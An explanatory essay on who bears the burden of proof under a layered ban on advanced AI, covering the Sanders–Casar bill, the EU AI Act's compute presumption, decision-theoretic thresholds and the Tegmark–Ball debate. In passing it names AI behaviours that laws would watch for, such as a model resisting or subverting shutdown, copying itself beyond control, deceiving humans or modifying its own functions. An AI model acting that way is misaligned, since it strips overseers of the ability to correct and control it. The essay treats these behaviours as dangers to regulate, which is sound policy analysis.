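# Who must prove what in a layered ban on advanced AI

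## Burdens of proof and the three tiers of a layered AI ban

A layered ban on advanced AI sets different legal rules for AI systems depending on how dangerous they may be. One rule forbids superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Another lets developers train less capable systems if they first obtain a licence. A third allows a system until someone detects a specified sign of danger, after which its operator must stop it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with roughly this structure in the US Congress.

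Officials need evidence to apply any of these rules, and evidence about advanced AI is often limited. Nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist yet, and even developers rarely know everything their existing models can do. A law therefore has to settle in advance who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Courts have dealt with that problem for centuries, and their vocabulary applies to AI with little change.

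### Two burdens, a standard and a default

According to FindLaw's legal dictionary entry *Burden of proof*, lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean a duty to produce evidence, a duty to persuade, and sometimes the degree of certainty that a court requires. A law can set each of these separately, so they need separate names.

The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011), a guide to administrative law (the law of agencies and permits), takes its definition from a Missouri case, Kinzenbaw v. Director of Revenue. Under that definition, a party must introduce enough evidence for the fact-finder to decide the issue, so that a judge does not dispose of it as a matter of law. The bar is fairly low, since the party needs only a prima facie case, which the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* defines as enough evidence to give a rational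 basis for a finding. A party that offers less can lose before anyone weighs the two sides' evidence.

Whoever bears the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is not enough. This burden and the burden of production can fall on different people in the same dispute. Suppose prosecutors charge Ann with assault after a bar fight, and she answers that she hit Ben to protect herself. In some US jurisdictions, according to *§ 4.05 Key Points*, the accused bears the burden of production on self-defence while the prosecution bears the burden of persuasion. Ann must first offer some evidence, such as her own testimony or that of a witness who saw Ben swing a bottle, or the jury will not consider self-defence. If she does, the prosecution must convince the jury that she did not act in self-defence, and jurors who remain undecided on that point must acquit her.

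Allocating the burden of proof differently could convict Ann on the same evidence. Suppose the jurors think there is a 30 per cent chance that she acted in self-defence. If the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, Ann is acquitted, because a 30 per cent chance leaves plenty of doubt. But if she must prove that self-defence is more likely than not, her defence fails, because the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

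The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. Four standards are common in US law, listed here from weakest to strongest.

- Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to wrongdoing. It lets a police officer stop someone briefly, and it is too weak to support a conviction or even an arrest.
- "More likely than not", which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, is the usual standard in civil cases. Anything above an even chance meets it.
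- Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim highly probable. US courts require it before a state can commit a person to a psychiatric hospital for an indefinite period against their will.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction.

Courts mostly refuse to put numbers on the higher standards of proof, but a small calculation shows how the standard and the burden of persuasion interact. Let p be the decision-maker's estimate of the probability that an AI system is safe, and let t be the standard, written as a probability of at least 0.5. If the developer must prove safety, the system goes ahead only when p is above t. If the regulator must prove danger, the system goes ahead unless 1 − p is above t, or equivalently, unless p is below 1 − t. The two rules give different answers for every p between 1 − t and t. When t is 0.5, that range has no width, so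 it hardly matters who bears the burden. When t is 0.95, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so who bears the burden decides almost every seriously disputed case.

The default is what happens when nobody proves anything. A new medicine stays off the shelves until a regulator approves it, whereas a new book stays on sale unless a court stops it. Usually the person who wants to depart from the default bears the burden of persuasion. The Black's Law Dictionary definition of burden of proof, reproduced by New York Courts, also covers cases where "the answer is simply too difficult to find". Questions about superintelligence may usually be that hard to answer, so the default would matter more for them than in a court case about a bar fight.

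Lawmakers can also use a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the decision-maker takes as true until the other side disproves it. Courts commonly presume, for example, that a letter with the right address and postage reached its destination, but the addressee may present evidence that it didn't. An AI law could similarly presume that any model above a certain size has dangerous abilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The regulator would then have to prove only the size. Presumptions are attractive when the fact that matters is hard to prove and another fact is easy to prove, but they do harm if the easily proved fact turns out to be a poor guide to the one that matters.

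### The things to be proved

Superintelligence has no settled definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the term generally refers to theoretical AI that surpasses both today's models and "artificial general intelligence", itself a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. A criminal statute needs a tighter definition, and small changes in wording affect which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes the introduced text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that equalled people in every domain but surpassed them in none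 would meet the earlier definition but not the later one. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often abbreviated FLOP. For large language models, a common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By this estimate, training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 1.1 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against hardware records, but they disagree on the threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill sets it at 10^25 operations, while a 2025 Senate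 bill, S. 2938, sets it ten times higher for an "advanced AI system," according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation.

Compute measures the size of an effort but is only a rough guide to what the resulting system can do, so regulators also need capability evaluations. These test, for example, whether a system can break into a computer network or guide a novice through the design of a weapon. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the model may only have needed better instructions or more attempts.

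A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, so it requires more than a set of test scores. The developer breaks the claim "this is safe" into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and explains why together they support the main claim. In the UK, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases. Because the argument is specific to its setting, a case for running a model inside a sealed laboratory gives little support for releasing the same model to the public.

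### What each tier asks, and of whom

The ban tier forbids superintelligence. If the law allows anyone to lift the ban, the people who want it lifted must show that superintelligence would be safe, and the ban stands if the decision-maker is still unsure. This is the hardest burden in the scheme because they must prove something general about systems that nobody may lawfully build for testing.

The licence tier also starts from a prohibition, but a developer can get permission for individual projects. The applicant must show that the planned training stays within limits on compute and capability. This is narrower than proving safety, and whether an applicant can do it may depend more on the size of the model than on how careful the developer is. Much of the evidence about compute consists of plans and hardware records that the applicant already holds. Evidence about capability is harder to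 supply because the model does not exist when the developer applies.

The tripwire tier reverses the default. A developer may continue without proving anything until the regulator shows that a stated sign of danger has appeared, such as a model trying to prevent its operators from shutting it down. If the regulator finds nothing, or never looks, the system keeps running. Because a full inquiry takes time, the law may let the regulator order a short interim halt on weaker evidence until the inquiry is finished. Police can similarly make a roadside stop on reasonable suspicion, with the verdict decided later.

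| Tier | Default | Who must prove | What they must prove | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbidden | Those who want the ban lifted | That superintelligence would be safe | The legislature, or a body to which it gives the power |
| Licence | Forbidden without a licence | The applicant | That training stays within compute and capability limits | The licensing authority |
| Tripwire | Allowed | The regulator | That a stated sign of danger has appeared | The regulator for an interim halt, a court or tribunal for a lasting stop |

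The table shows who bears the burden of persuasion, but the burden of production can fall on a different party. In the tripwire tier, the regulator has to persuade, but the developer holds nearly all the logs and test results. A law could require the developer to hand them over without making it prove its innocence. The last column also matters, because a licensing authority or a court applies a standard of proof and can give reasons that a losing party may challenge, while legislators voting on whether to repeal a ban apply no standard unless the law requires some other body to make a finding first.

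### A layered ban before Congress

The most developed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill, which is not law, would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also forbid any system with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, sets out these traits. Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, would pause at once. Stan reports that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

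The ban and the precursor clause correspond to the ban tier, and the charters to the licence tier. The pause between them fits neither, because its end depends on the department's progress. A developer with excellent evidence about its own model could not use it until the department was ready to receive it. The tripwire element is the least developed. In their summary, Sanders and Casar task the new agency with monitoring the most advanced systems at every stage and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but they do not state there how sure the agency must be before it steps in. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals more directly with stopping systems.

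Some people who build these systems support the idea. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the worry and praised the sponsors, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Legislators elsewhere have taken up the outright ban on its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that UK lawmakers are seeking to prohibit superintelligent AI, and that the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

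S. 2938 pursues some of the same ends more cautiously. It would have the government gather evidence before choosing what to prohibit, whereas Sanders and Casar would prohibit first. According to the unofficial copy on Congress.wiki, the bill would create a federal programme to test advanced systems and advise Congress on whether they might reach superintelligence or escape human control. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent framework within 360 days of enactment.

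Sanders defended that order in a Senate speech on 1 December 2026. He allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced and added, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). In legal terms, he was arguing for a default while conceding that it might prove wrong. The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. But Sanders plans to try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). To become law, the bill would still have to pass the House and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

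### System M

System M is a hypothetical language model with 110 billion parameters. Its developer trained it with 9.9 × 10^24 operations, one per cent below the legal cap of 10^25. The developer says it is an ordinary coding assistant, while the regulator suspects it can do much more. Neither has yet proved its position.

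## Choosing who must prove and how strongly

Any rule for deciding a case like System M's will sometimes lead the regulator to halt a harmless system or let a dangerous one run. Changing the standard of proof to make one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), compares choosing a standard to a fisherman choosing a net. A finer mesh lets fewer valuable fish escape but catches more fish that nobody will buy. The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be, just as the right mesh depends on what each kind of fish is worth.

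### From costs to a threshold

Let d be the decision-maker's estimate of the probability that a system is dangerous. Let H be the loss from halting a safe system, and C the loss from letting a dangerous one continue.

1. Halting is a mistake only if the system is safe. The probability of that is 1 − d, so the expected cost of halting is (1 − d)H.
2. Continuing is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is dC.
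3. Halting is the cheaper choice when dC > (1 − d)H.
4. Adding dH to both sides gives d(H + C) > H, and dividing by H + C gives d > H/(H + C).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, so high stakes alone justify neither a strict standard nor a lax one, as Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof*.

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. His version of step 3, given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, replaces danger with guilt and a halt with conviction. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent (Jellema 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision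 Theory*). Three other ratios show how much the threshold can vary.

| Assumed costs | Working | Halt when the probability of danger exceeds | Nearest familiar standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 99H | H/(H + 99H) | 1% | Reasonable suspicion, though 1% is probably weaker |
| C = H | H/(H + H) | 50% | More likely than not |
| H = 19C | 19C/(19C + C) | 95% | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The match in the first row is approximate. Reasonable suspicion has no official probability, and a general worry about a new kind of system might reach 1 per cent without amounting to reasonable suspicion.

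A threshold below 50 per cent also moves the burden of persuasion to the developer. "Halt if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent" is the same rule as "halt unless the developer shows a 99 per cent chance of safety". A politician could accurately describe it as requiring only a suspicion of danger to halt, or near-certainty of safety to proceed.

H and C are hard to measure. Laurence Tribe, another law professor, objected in 1971 that Kaplan counted only the consequences of mistakes, although correct decisions have good and bad consequences too. For instance, rightly halting a dangerous system still wastes the money spent training it. To account for this, H should be how much worse it is to halt a safe system than to let it run, and C should be how much worse it is to let a dangerous system run than to halt it. This correction can change the standard of proof a lot. Jellema cites a survey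 of proposals that all treated a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal but valued correct verdicts differently, and their standards of proof ranged from 55 to 95 per cent.

People in different positions also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Jellema describes a 2011 study in which Scurich and John asked about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under the formula, the patients' answer gives a threshold above 99 per cent and the psychiatrists' gives 12.5 per cent. AI developers and people who fear AI might well differ as much, and a legislature would still have to choose between their views.

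Jellema suggests estimating how much weight each outcome should carry, seeing what threshold follows, and revising whichever looks less reasonable. His example is an invented law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. His first estimates gave a threshold of about 10 per cent, which he thought far too low. He then gave wrongful detention seven times as much weight, with a matching change for rightful detention, and arrived at about 50 per cent. The method makes assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them. It also lets a legislature that already knows which threshold it wants choose weights that produce it.

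### Who has the evidence

The formula starts from an estimate of d, and someone has to pay for the evidence behind that estimate. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) argues that a court should put the burden of proof on whichever side can meet it at the lower expected cost. Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" for what other lawyers call the burden of production. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other side never presents it, because doing so would cost money without changing the outcome. The expected cost of giving a side the burden is therefore the probability that its claim is true, multiplied by what it would spend to prove it.

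If a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the regulator might spend $20 million proving danger if it is dangerous, and the developer $1 million proving safety if it is safe. The expected cost is 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million, with the burden on the regulator, and 0.9 × $1 million, or $900,000, with the burden on the developer, so the developer should produce the evidence. But if proving safety cost $3 million, the expected cost of putting the burden on the developer would be $2.7 million, and the regulator should have it. The burden is better placed on developers when they can get evidence cheaply, but the rarer danger is, the stronger the case for placing it on regulators, because otherwise every developer of a harmless system has to pay for a proof.

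Access to evidence explains why some existing rules place the burden of proof where they do. Hay and Spier give the example of the US Tax Court, where the government brings the claim but taxpayers generally bear the burden because they know their own finances best. AI developers are in a similar position with their logs and test results, which is a good argument for making them hand over evidence. It is a weaker argument for making them persuade anyone, because Hay and Spier treat the required level of confidence as a separate choice and assume that evidence exists that would settle the question. For superintelligence, there may be no such evidence.

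### Conduct before the hearing

A rule of proof affects what people do before an official hears any case. Kaplow notes that a low threshold of proof deters harmful acts but also chills harmless ones, because people who have done nothing wrong fear that a court will find against them by mistake. The best threshold depends on how many people of each kind would change their plans. Weak evidence should be enough where the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk, while the law should require strong evidence in the opposite case.

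Raising the standard of proof can even produce more false findings, although each innocent person faces a smaller risk of one. A higher standard deters fewer people from harmless activity, so more of that activity comes before the courts.

Kaplow treats licences separately because licensing directly controls future conduct. For them, he recommends something close to the formula's comparison of costs. A driving examiner should want more assurance of safe driving from someone who will carry hazardous cargo than from an ordinary motorist. Licensing also influences earlier decisions. A drug company, for example, chooses its research with approval in mind. An AI developer who expects to have to prove safety has a reason to spend more on safety research, but also to drop harmless projects that would be expensive to document. A fixed compute cap adds an incentive to stop just below it, as System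 M's developer did.

Economists disagree about whether where the burden falls has such effects. In Hay and Spier's model, if the law demands a sensible level of care, a defendant will take that care whoever bears the burden. Less intuitively, Sanchirico (2008) finds in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that incentives are strongest when the burden falls on the party whose conduct is not in question. For AI that would usually be the regulator, which conflicts with the argument for placing the burden on the party with easier access to the evidence. A tripwire law could satisfy both arguments by separating the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion.

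### Losses that nobody can undo

A mistaken halt is usually easier to undo than a catastrophe. A regulator that wrongly halts a system can lift the order a month later, and the losses stop growing, but once a developer has released a system that copies itself beyond anyone's control, nobody can recall it. Some halts still do permanent harm, as when a company fails or a patient dies waiting for a drug that the system would have helped to discover.

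That difference makes waiting valuable. In a 1974 paper about developing wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of options against any irreversible step. Going ahead can therefore be wrong even when it looks slightly better on current evidence.

The threshold for a short halt depends heavily on what research can establish during it. Take C = H, so that the threshold for a permanent halt is 50 per cent, and suppose the loss from a one-year halt is a twentieth of H. If research during the year is certain to establish whether the system is dangerous, the threshold for the one-year halt is (H/20)/(H/20 + H), or about 5 per cent. If the research has only a one in ten chance of settling the matter, and the regulator otherwise has to decide on the old evidence, the threshold is 33 per cent. At one in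 twenty, it is 50 per cent, the same as for a permanent halt. Supporters of a pause therefore need a credible account of what anyone will learn during it.

### Should developers or regulators go first?

In late 2025 Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated a ban on superintelligence, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* contains the transcript. Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Ball had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

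In the debate, Tegmark defended something closer to licensing. Regulators would list the harms society won't accept and sort systems into classes by risk, much as they do with medicines. Translation software would face very light requirements. For a system that might escape human control, the company would have to make a quantitative safety case to independent experts who have no financial stake. He thinks nobody could yet make that case for superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years.

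His main argument is that learning from mistakes fails once a technology is powerful enough that a single mistake is too many. That approach worked for fire and cars because people survived the early accidents and then added fire codes and seat belts. But nobody proposes allowing the open sale of hydrogen bombs and regulating them only after the first war.

Others reach Tegmark's conclusion because developers know their systems best and are the most able to test them, so it seems perverse to let them build whatever they like until an outsider proves it unsafe. Bridge builders and toy makers already have to show that their products are safe. Sceptics reply that most of those rules followed decades of experience with real accidents, and that there is no such experience yet with advanced AI. They also distinguish between showing that one product is safe, as drug regulators require, and showing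 that a whole kind of technology can be safe. A ban on superintelligence that lifts only on proof would require the second, which is much harder.

Ball denies that regulators could sensibly ask for either. Nobody can prove a negative, he argues, and aviation regulators require specific technical statements about a plane's parts, not proof that it will never crash. Nobody has worked out the equivalent statements for a general-purpose AI system. He also thinks pre-approval would widen in scope. He wouldn't worry much about judges voting on whether a new model would take over the world, because they would nearly always say it wouldn't. But a panel that represented unions and other interests, and had to consider the whole economy, might reject an excellent model because it threatened jobs.

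His other complaint is that pre-approval blocks benefits that nobody can count in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, designed its trials for diseases that work in much the same way in everyone. Many cancers turn out to need individually tailored treatments, which the trial system makes hard to develop. The officials who wrote the rules could not have listed those missing treatments as a drawback. Ball therefore says that Tegmark and anyone else proposing such a regime face "a high burden of proof", which he thinks they have not met.

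The debate's host thought the real disagreement was about probability, but the relative harm of the disaster and of halting matters just as much. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if companies remained free to launch superintelligence. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at 0.01 per cent, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. Rearranging the formula shows that halting is the better choice when C/H exceeds (1 − d)/d. At 90 per cent the threshold is one ninth, so halting would be worthwhile even if it did almost nine times as much harm as the disaster. At 0.01 per cent the threshold is 9,999. Someone who thought human extinction 10,000 times worse than a long delay could accept Ball's probability and still want the halt.

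Ball's better arguments are therefore about H. They give good reason to suspect that official estimates of H are too low, but they don't show by how much, and new technologies also cause harms that nobody foresaw. He accepts part of the case against waiting for damage, namely that if a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, suing OpenAI would recover very little of the loss.

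He has also changed his position as evidence came in. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill about models that might enable cyber or biological disasters, partly because he doubted that models would soon be capable enough. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and did much better at biology and hacking. A year later, he supported SB 53, a narrower California law. Adjusting to evidence in this way is reasonable for risks that give warning, but Tegmark worries about a danger that might come without any.

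### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Ball described Tegmark's approach as based on the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy that comes in several strengths. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That version doesn't specify who must prove what. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity that threatens health or the environment.

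The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he objected that the strong version forbids every option, including precaution itself. If anything that might do serious harm must wait for proof that it is safe, so must regulation, because it can do serious harm too. A slow drug regulator, for example, protects patients from bad medicines but lets some die for lack of good ones. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and neglect others, especially when a vivid example comes easily to mind.

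A ban on superintelligence is open to the same objection. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but banning it might delay cures or help a less careful government build it first. Ball fears that a ban would give an officially approved group a monopoly on the research. A legislator who required proof of safety for every option could therefore choose none.

Defenders of the principle have replied by narrowing it. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency requirement: the level of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Suppose there is better evidence that AI could escape control than that a ban would lead to a comparable disaster. A legislator can then set a level that the evidence for the first danger meets and the evidence for the second does not, so the principle supports a ban without also ruling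 it out.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would restrict the precautionary principle to choices where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care fairly little about what they might gain beyond the safe option. In those cases, he argues, it is reasonable to avoid the worst outcome. Tegmark could accept that superintelligence fits this description, since he sees little benefit in having it in three years instead of 20, but Ball expects enormous gains from systems that others might call superintelligent, so he could not. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes, as long as officials also count what the precautions cost.

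The strong version can also be read as a rule that makes not building the default until somebody proves that building is safe. This reading avoids the paralysis of condemning every option, but a legislator still has to explain why not building should be the default. For superintelligence, the best reason is probably that people who decline to build it now can change their minds later. That reason is less convincing for a diagnostic system that hospitals already use, because patients could die the same week it is switched off.

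### Why the tiers can have different standards

A layered ban can rationally use several standards of proof because the harm from a mistake varies from tier to tier, as does the fact in dispute. A wrongly granted licence allows a training run that exceeds the limits, and most such runs would probably not end in catastrophe. The expected harm from that mistake is therefore the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that an over-limit run leads to one.

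The next table uses invented numbers and measures harm in units, where one unit is the harm from wrongly refusing one licence. Wrongly keeping the ban on superintelligence does 100 units of harm, and a catastrophe does 9,900. One in 9,900 over-limit runs leads to a catastrophe, as does one in 9,900 systems that show a tripwire's sign of danger. A lasting stop does more harm than a refused licence because people already depend on the system. The interim halt is short, and the inquiry that follows it is assumed to settle the question.

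| Decision | Cost of wrongly stopping | Cost of wrongly allowing | What must be probable enough | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 100 | 9,900 | Superintelligence would be catastrophic | 1% |
| Refuse a licence | 1 | 1 | The run would exceed the limits | 50% |
| Order a lasting stop | 3 | 1 | The sign of danger has appeared | 75% |
| Order an interim halt | 0.05 | 1 | The sign of danger has appeared | About 5% |

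On these assumptions, people who want the ban lifted must show a 99 per cent chance that superintelligence would not be catastrophic. A licence applicant need only show that compliance is more likely than not. For a lasting stop, the regulator needs something like clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers sometimes equate with 75 per cent. It needs much less for an interim halt.

The Sanders–Casar bill includes prison terms, and Ross argues that the standard of proof for a conviction should not depend on expected consequences. If it did, the state could imprison people on reasonable suspicion once crime became bad enough. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe might justify halting a project, but it would not justify jailing the person who ran it. The criminal charge can be narrower, though. Kaplow observes that in a case of driving without a licence, prosecutors may need to prove only that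 the person drove, not that the driving was harmful. Similarly, prosecutors could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer trained a model without a licence, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

The weakest number in the table is the one-in-9,900 chance that an over-limit run leads to a catastrophe. If the chance were one in 100, the loss from wrongly granting a licence would be 99 units, and the threshold for refusing one would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The same change in the tripwire tier would cut the threshold for a lasting stop from 75 per cent to about 3 per cent. Anyone who wants the regulator to meet a high standard before stopping a system must therefore believe either that a stop would cause very large losses or that the listed signs of danger seldom lead to disaster.

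## Deciding which tier a system belongs to

Someone must decide which tier System M belongs to before the developer and the regulator can argue about proof. Suppose an official, after reading all the evidence, thinks it 60 per cent likely that System M is the harmless coding assistant its developer describes. This example keeps the invented thresholds used above and treats harmlessness as the issue in every tier. In the ban tier, the developer needs 99 per cent and loses. In the licence tier, it needs just over 50 per cent and wins. In the tripwire tier, the regulator must show danger to 75 per cent and reaches only 40, so the system keeps running. If the official's estimate of harmlessness fell to 40 per cent, the developer would lose in the licence tier too, but the system would still run in the tripwire tier because the likelihood of danger would be only 60 per cent.

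Classification also needs a burden of proof, which can make even the strictest rule in the law ineffective. A ban might require 99 per cent confidence that a system is safe, but apply only if the regulator first proves that the system is more likely than not superintelligent. A system with a 40 per cent chance of being superintelligent would then fall outside the ban, and its developer would never have to show that it is safe.

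Lawmakers can sort systems by how much compute went into them, by what they can do in tests, or by what they might become.

| Sorting by | Fact in dispute | Who holds the evidence | How the sorting fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training used | The developer and its chip supplier | It misses efficient dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Tested capability | Whether the system can do a stated task now | The developer, and any outsider with enough access | It comes after training, and weak tests miss real abilities |
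| Potential | What the system could do after changes, or help others to build | Nobody has all of it, so both sides rely on forecasts | It can catch almost any capable system |

### Compute and the European presumption

Compute gives the parties the least to argue about, because once they agree how to count operations, they can settle most disputes by checking records. But it may be a poor measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations would match one that had needed nearly 2 × 10^25 a year earlier, yet it would fall below a 10^25 threshold that the earlier model exceeded.

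The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows for such errors by making compute the basis of a rebuttable presumption. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model belongs in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because proving this for each model would be slow, the Act presumes it whenever training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can amend that figure as technology changes.

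Article 52, as adopted, lets the provider (usually the developer) answer the presumption in three steps.

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", but the Act attaches no probability to that phrase.
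3. The Commission decides. If the arguments don't persuade it, the model stays in the class.

The provider thus bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. These can be heavy burdens, because a provider planning a large training run may have to make its argument before it has a finished model to test.

Below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. Starting six months after the decision, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Act gives this right to providers whose models the Commission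 has designated, and does not expressly extend it to those whose models crossed the threshold and who failed to rebut the presumption.

The presumption does not apply to System M, so the Commission would have to build a case against it. Two per cent more compute would have put much the same model above the threshold, and its developer would have had to rebut the presumption. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same figure but allows no rebuttal, so any system that crossed it would fall under the pause.

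### Tested capability

A capability test measures something closer to what worries lawmakers, but nobody can run it until the model exists. If a law forbids developing a system with a certain ability, developers may therefore learn that they have broken it only after they have done so. An applicant can forecast the ability from smaller models, but the decision then rests on a prediction rather than a test result.

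A statute that compares systems with people also has to specify whether a system must beat an average adult or the best specialist, and on which tasks, because a model can be very good at mathematics and poor at running a shop.

Whether a definition requires a system to equal people or exceed them could decide a real case. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If that term means AI that equals human reasoning, a system that qualified would probably count as superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's early summary. But it would fall outside the main definition in the bill they unveiled three weeks later, which Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders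 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

### What a system could become

The early summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman or human-level abilities. Without this wording, a developer could build almost all of a forbidden system and leave the last step to its customers. Users can change a trained model by training it further, connecting it to other software or removing its safeguards, sometimes at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

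The classification then depends heavily on what "easily" means. American courts have faced a similar word in gun law, which treats a weapon as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. In United States v. TRW Rifle (2006), an appeals court held that about two hours' work with ordinary tools was quick enough, and an earlier court had accepted a full working day in an equipped machine shop. A legislature could set a similar limit for AI in days of work or in compute. It would still be awkward to prove that someone can easily turn a model into a superintelligence, because the most convincing evidence would come from actually converting it.

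The bill's precursor clause looks even further ahead. According to Reason, a trait counts as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six such traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. Between them, Reason and Roll Call report that the listed traits include the capacity to:

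- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A regulator could test for some of these capabilities more easily than others. Researchers can measure help with weapons by comparing how far novices get on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. Deception is harder to define, since a program that bluffs at poker also deceives humans. "Modify its own functions" might mean that a model retrains itself, or merely that a coding agent edits the file containing its own instructions. On the broader reading, System M could fall in the ban tier just for working as an ordinary coding assistant, even though it stays below the compute cap.

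"Could lead to" also makes any standard of proof easier to meet. Suppose experts agree that a trait has a 3 per cent chance of leading to superintelligence. A prosecutor might prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trait could lead to superintelligence, but could never show that it probably would. Congress would presumably have settled this question for the six traits it listed, so the dispute would be about whether a system has one of them. If courts treated the list as a set of examples, they would also have to decide whether an unlisted trait, such as long-term memory, could lead to superintelligence.

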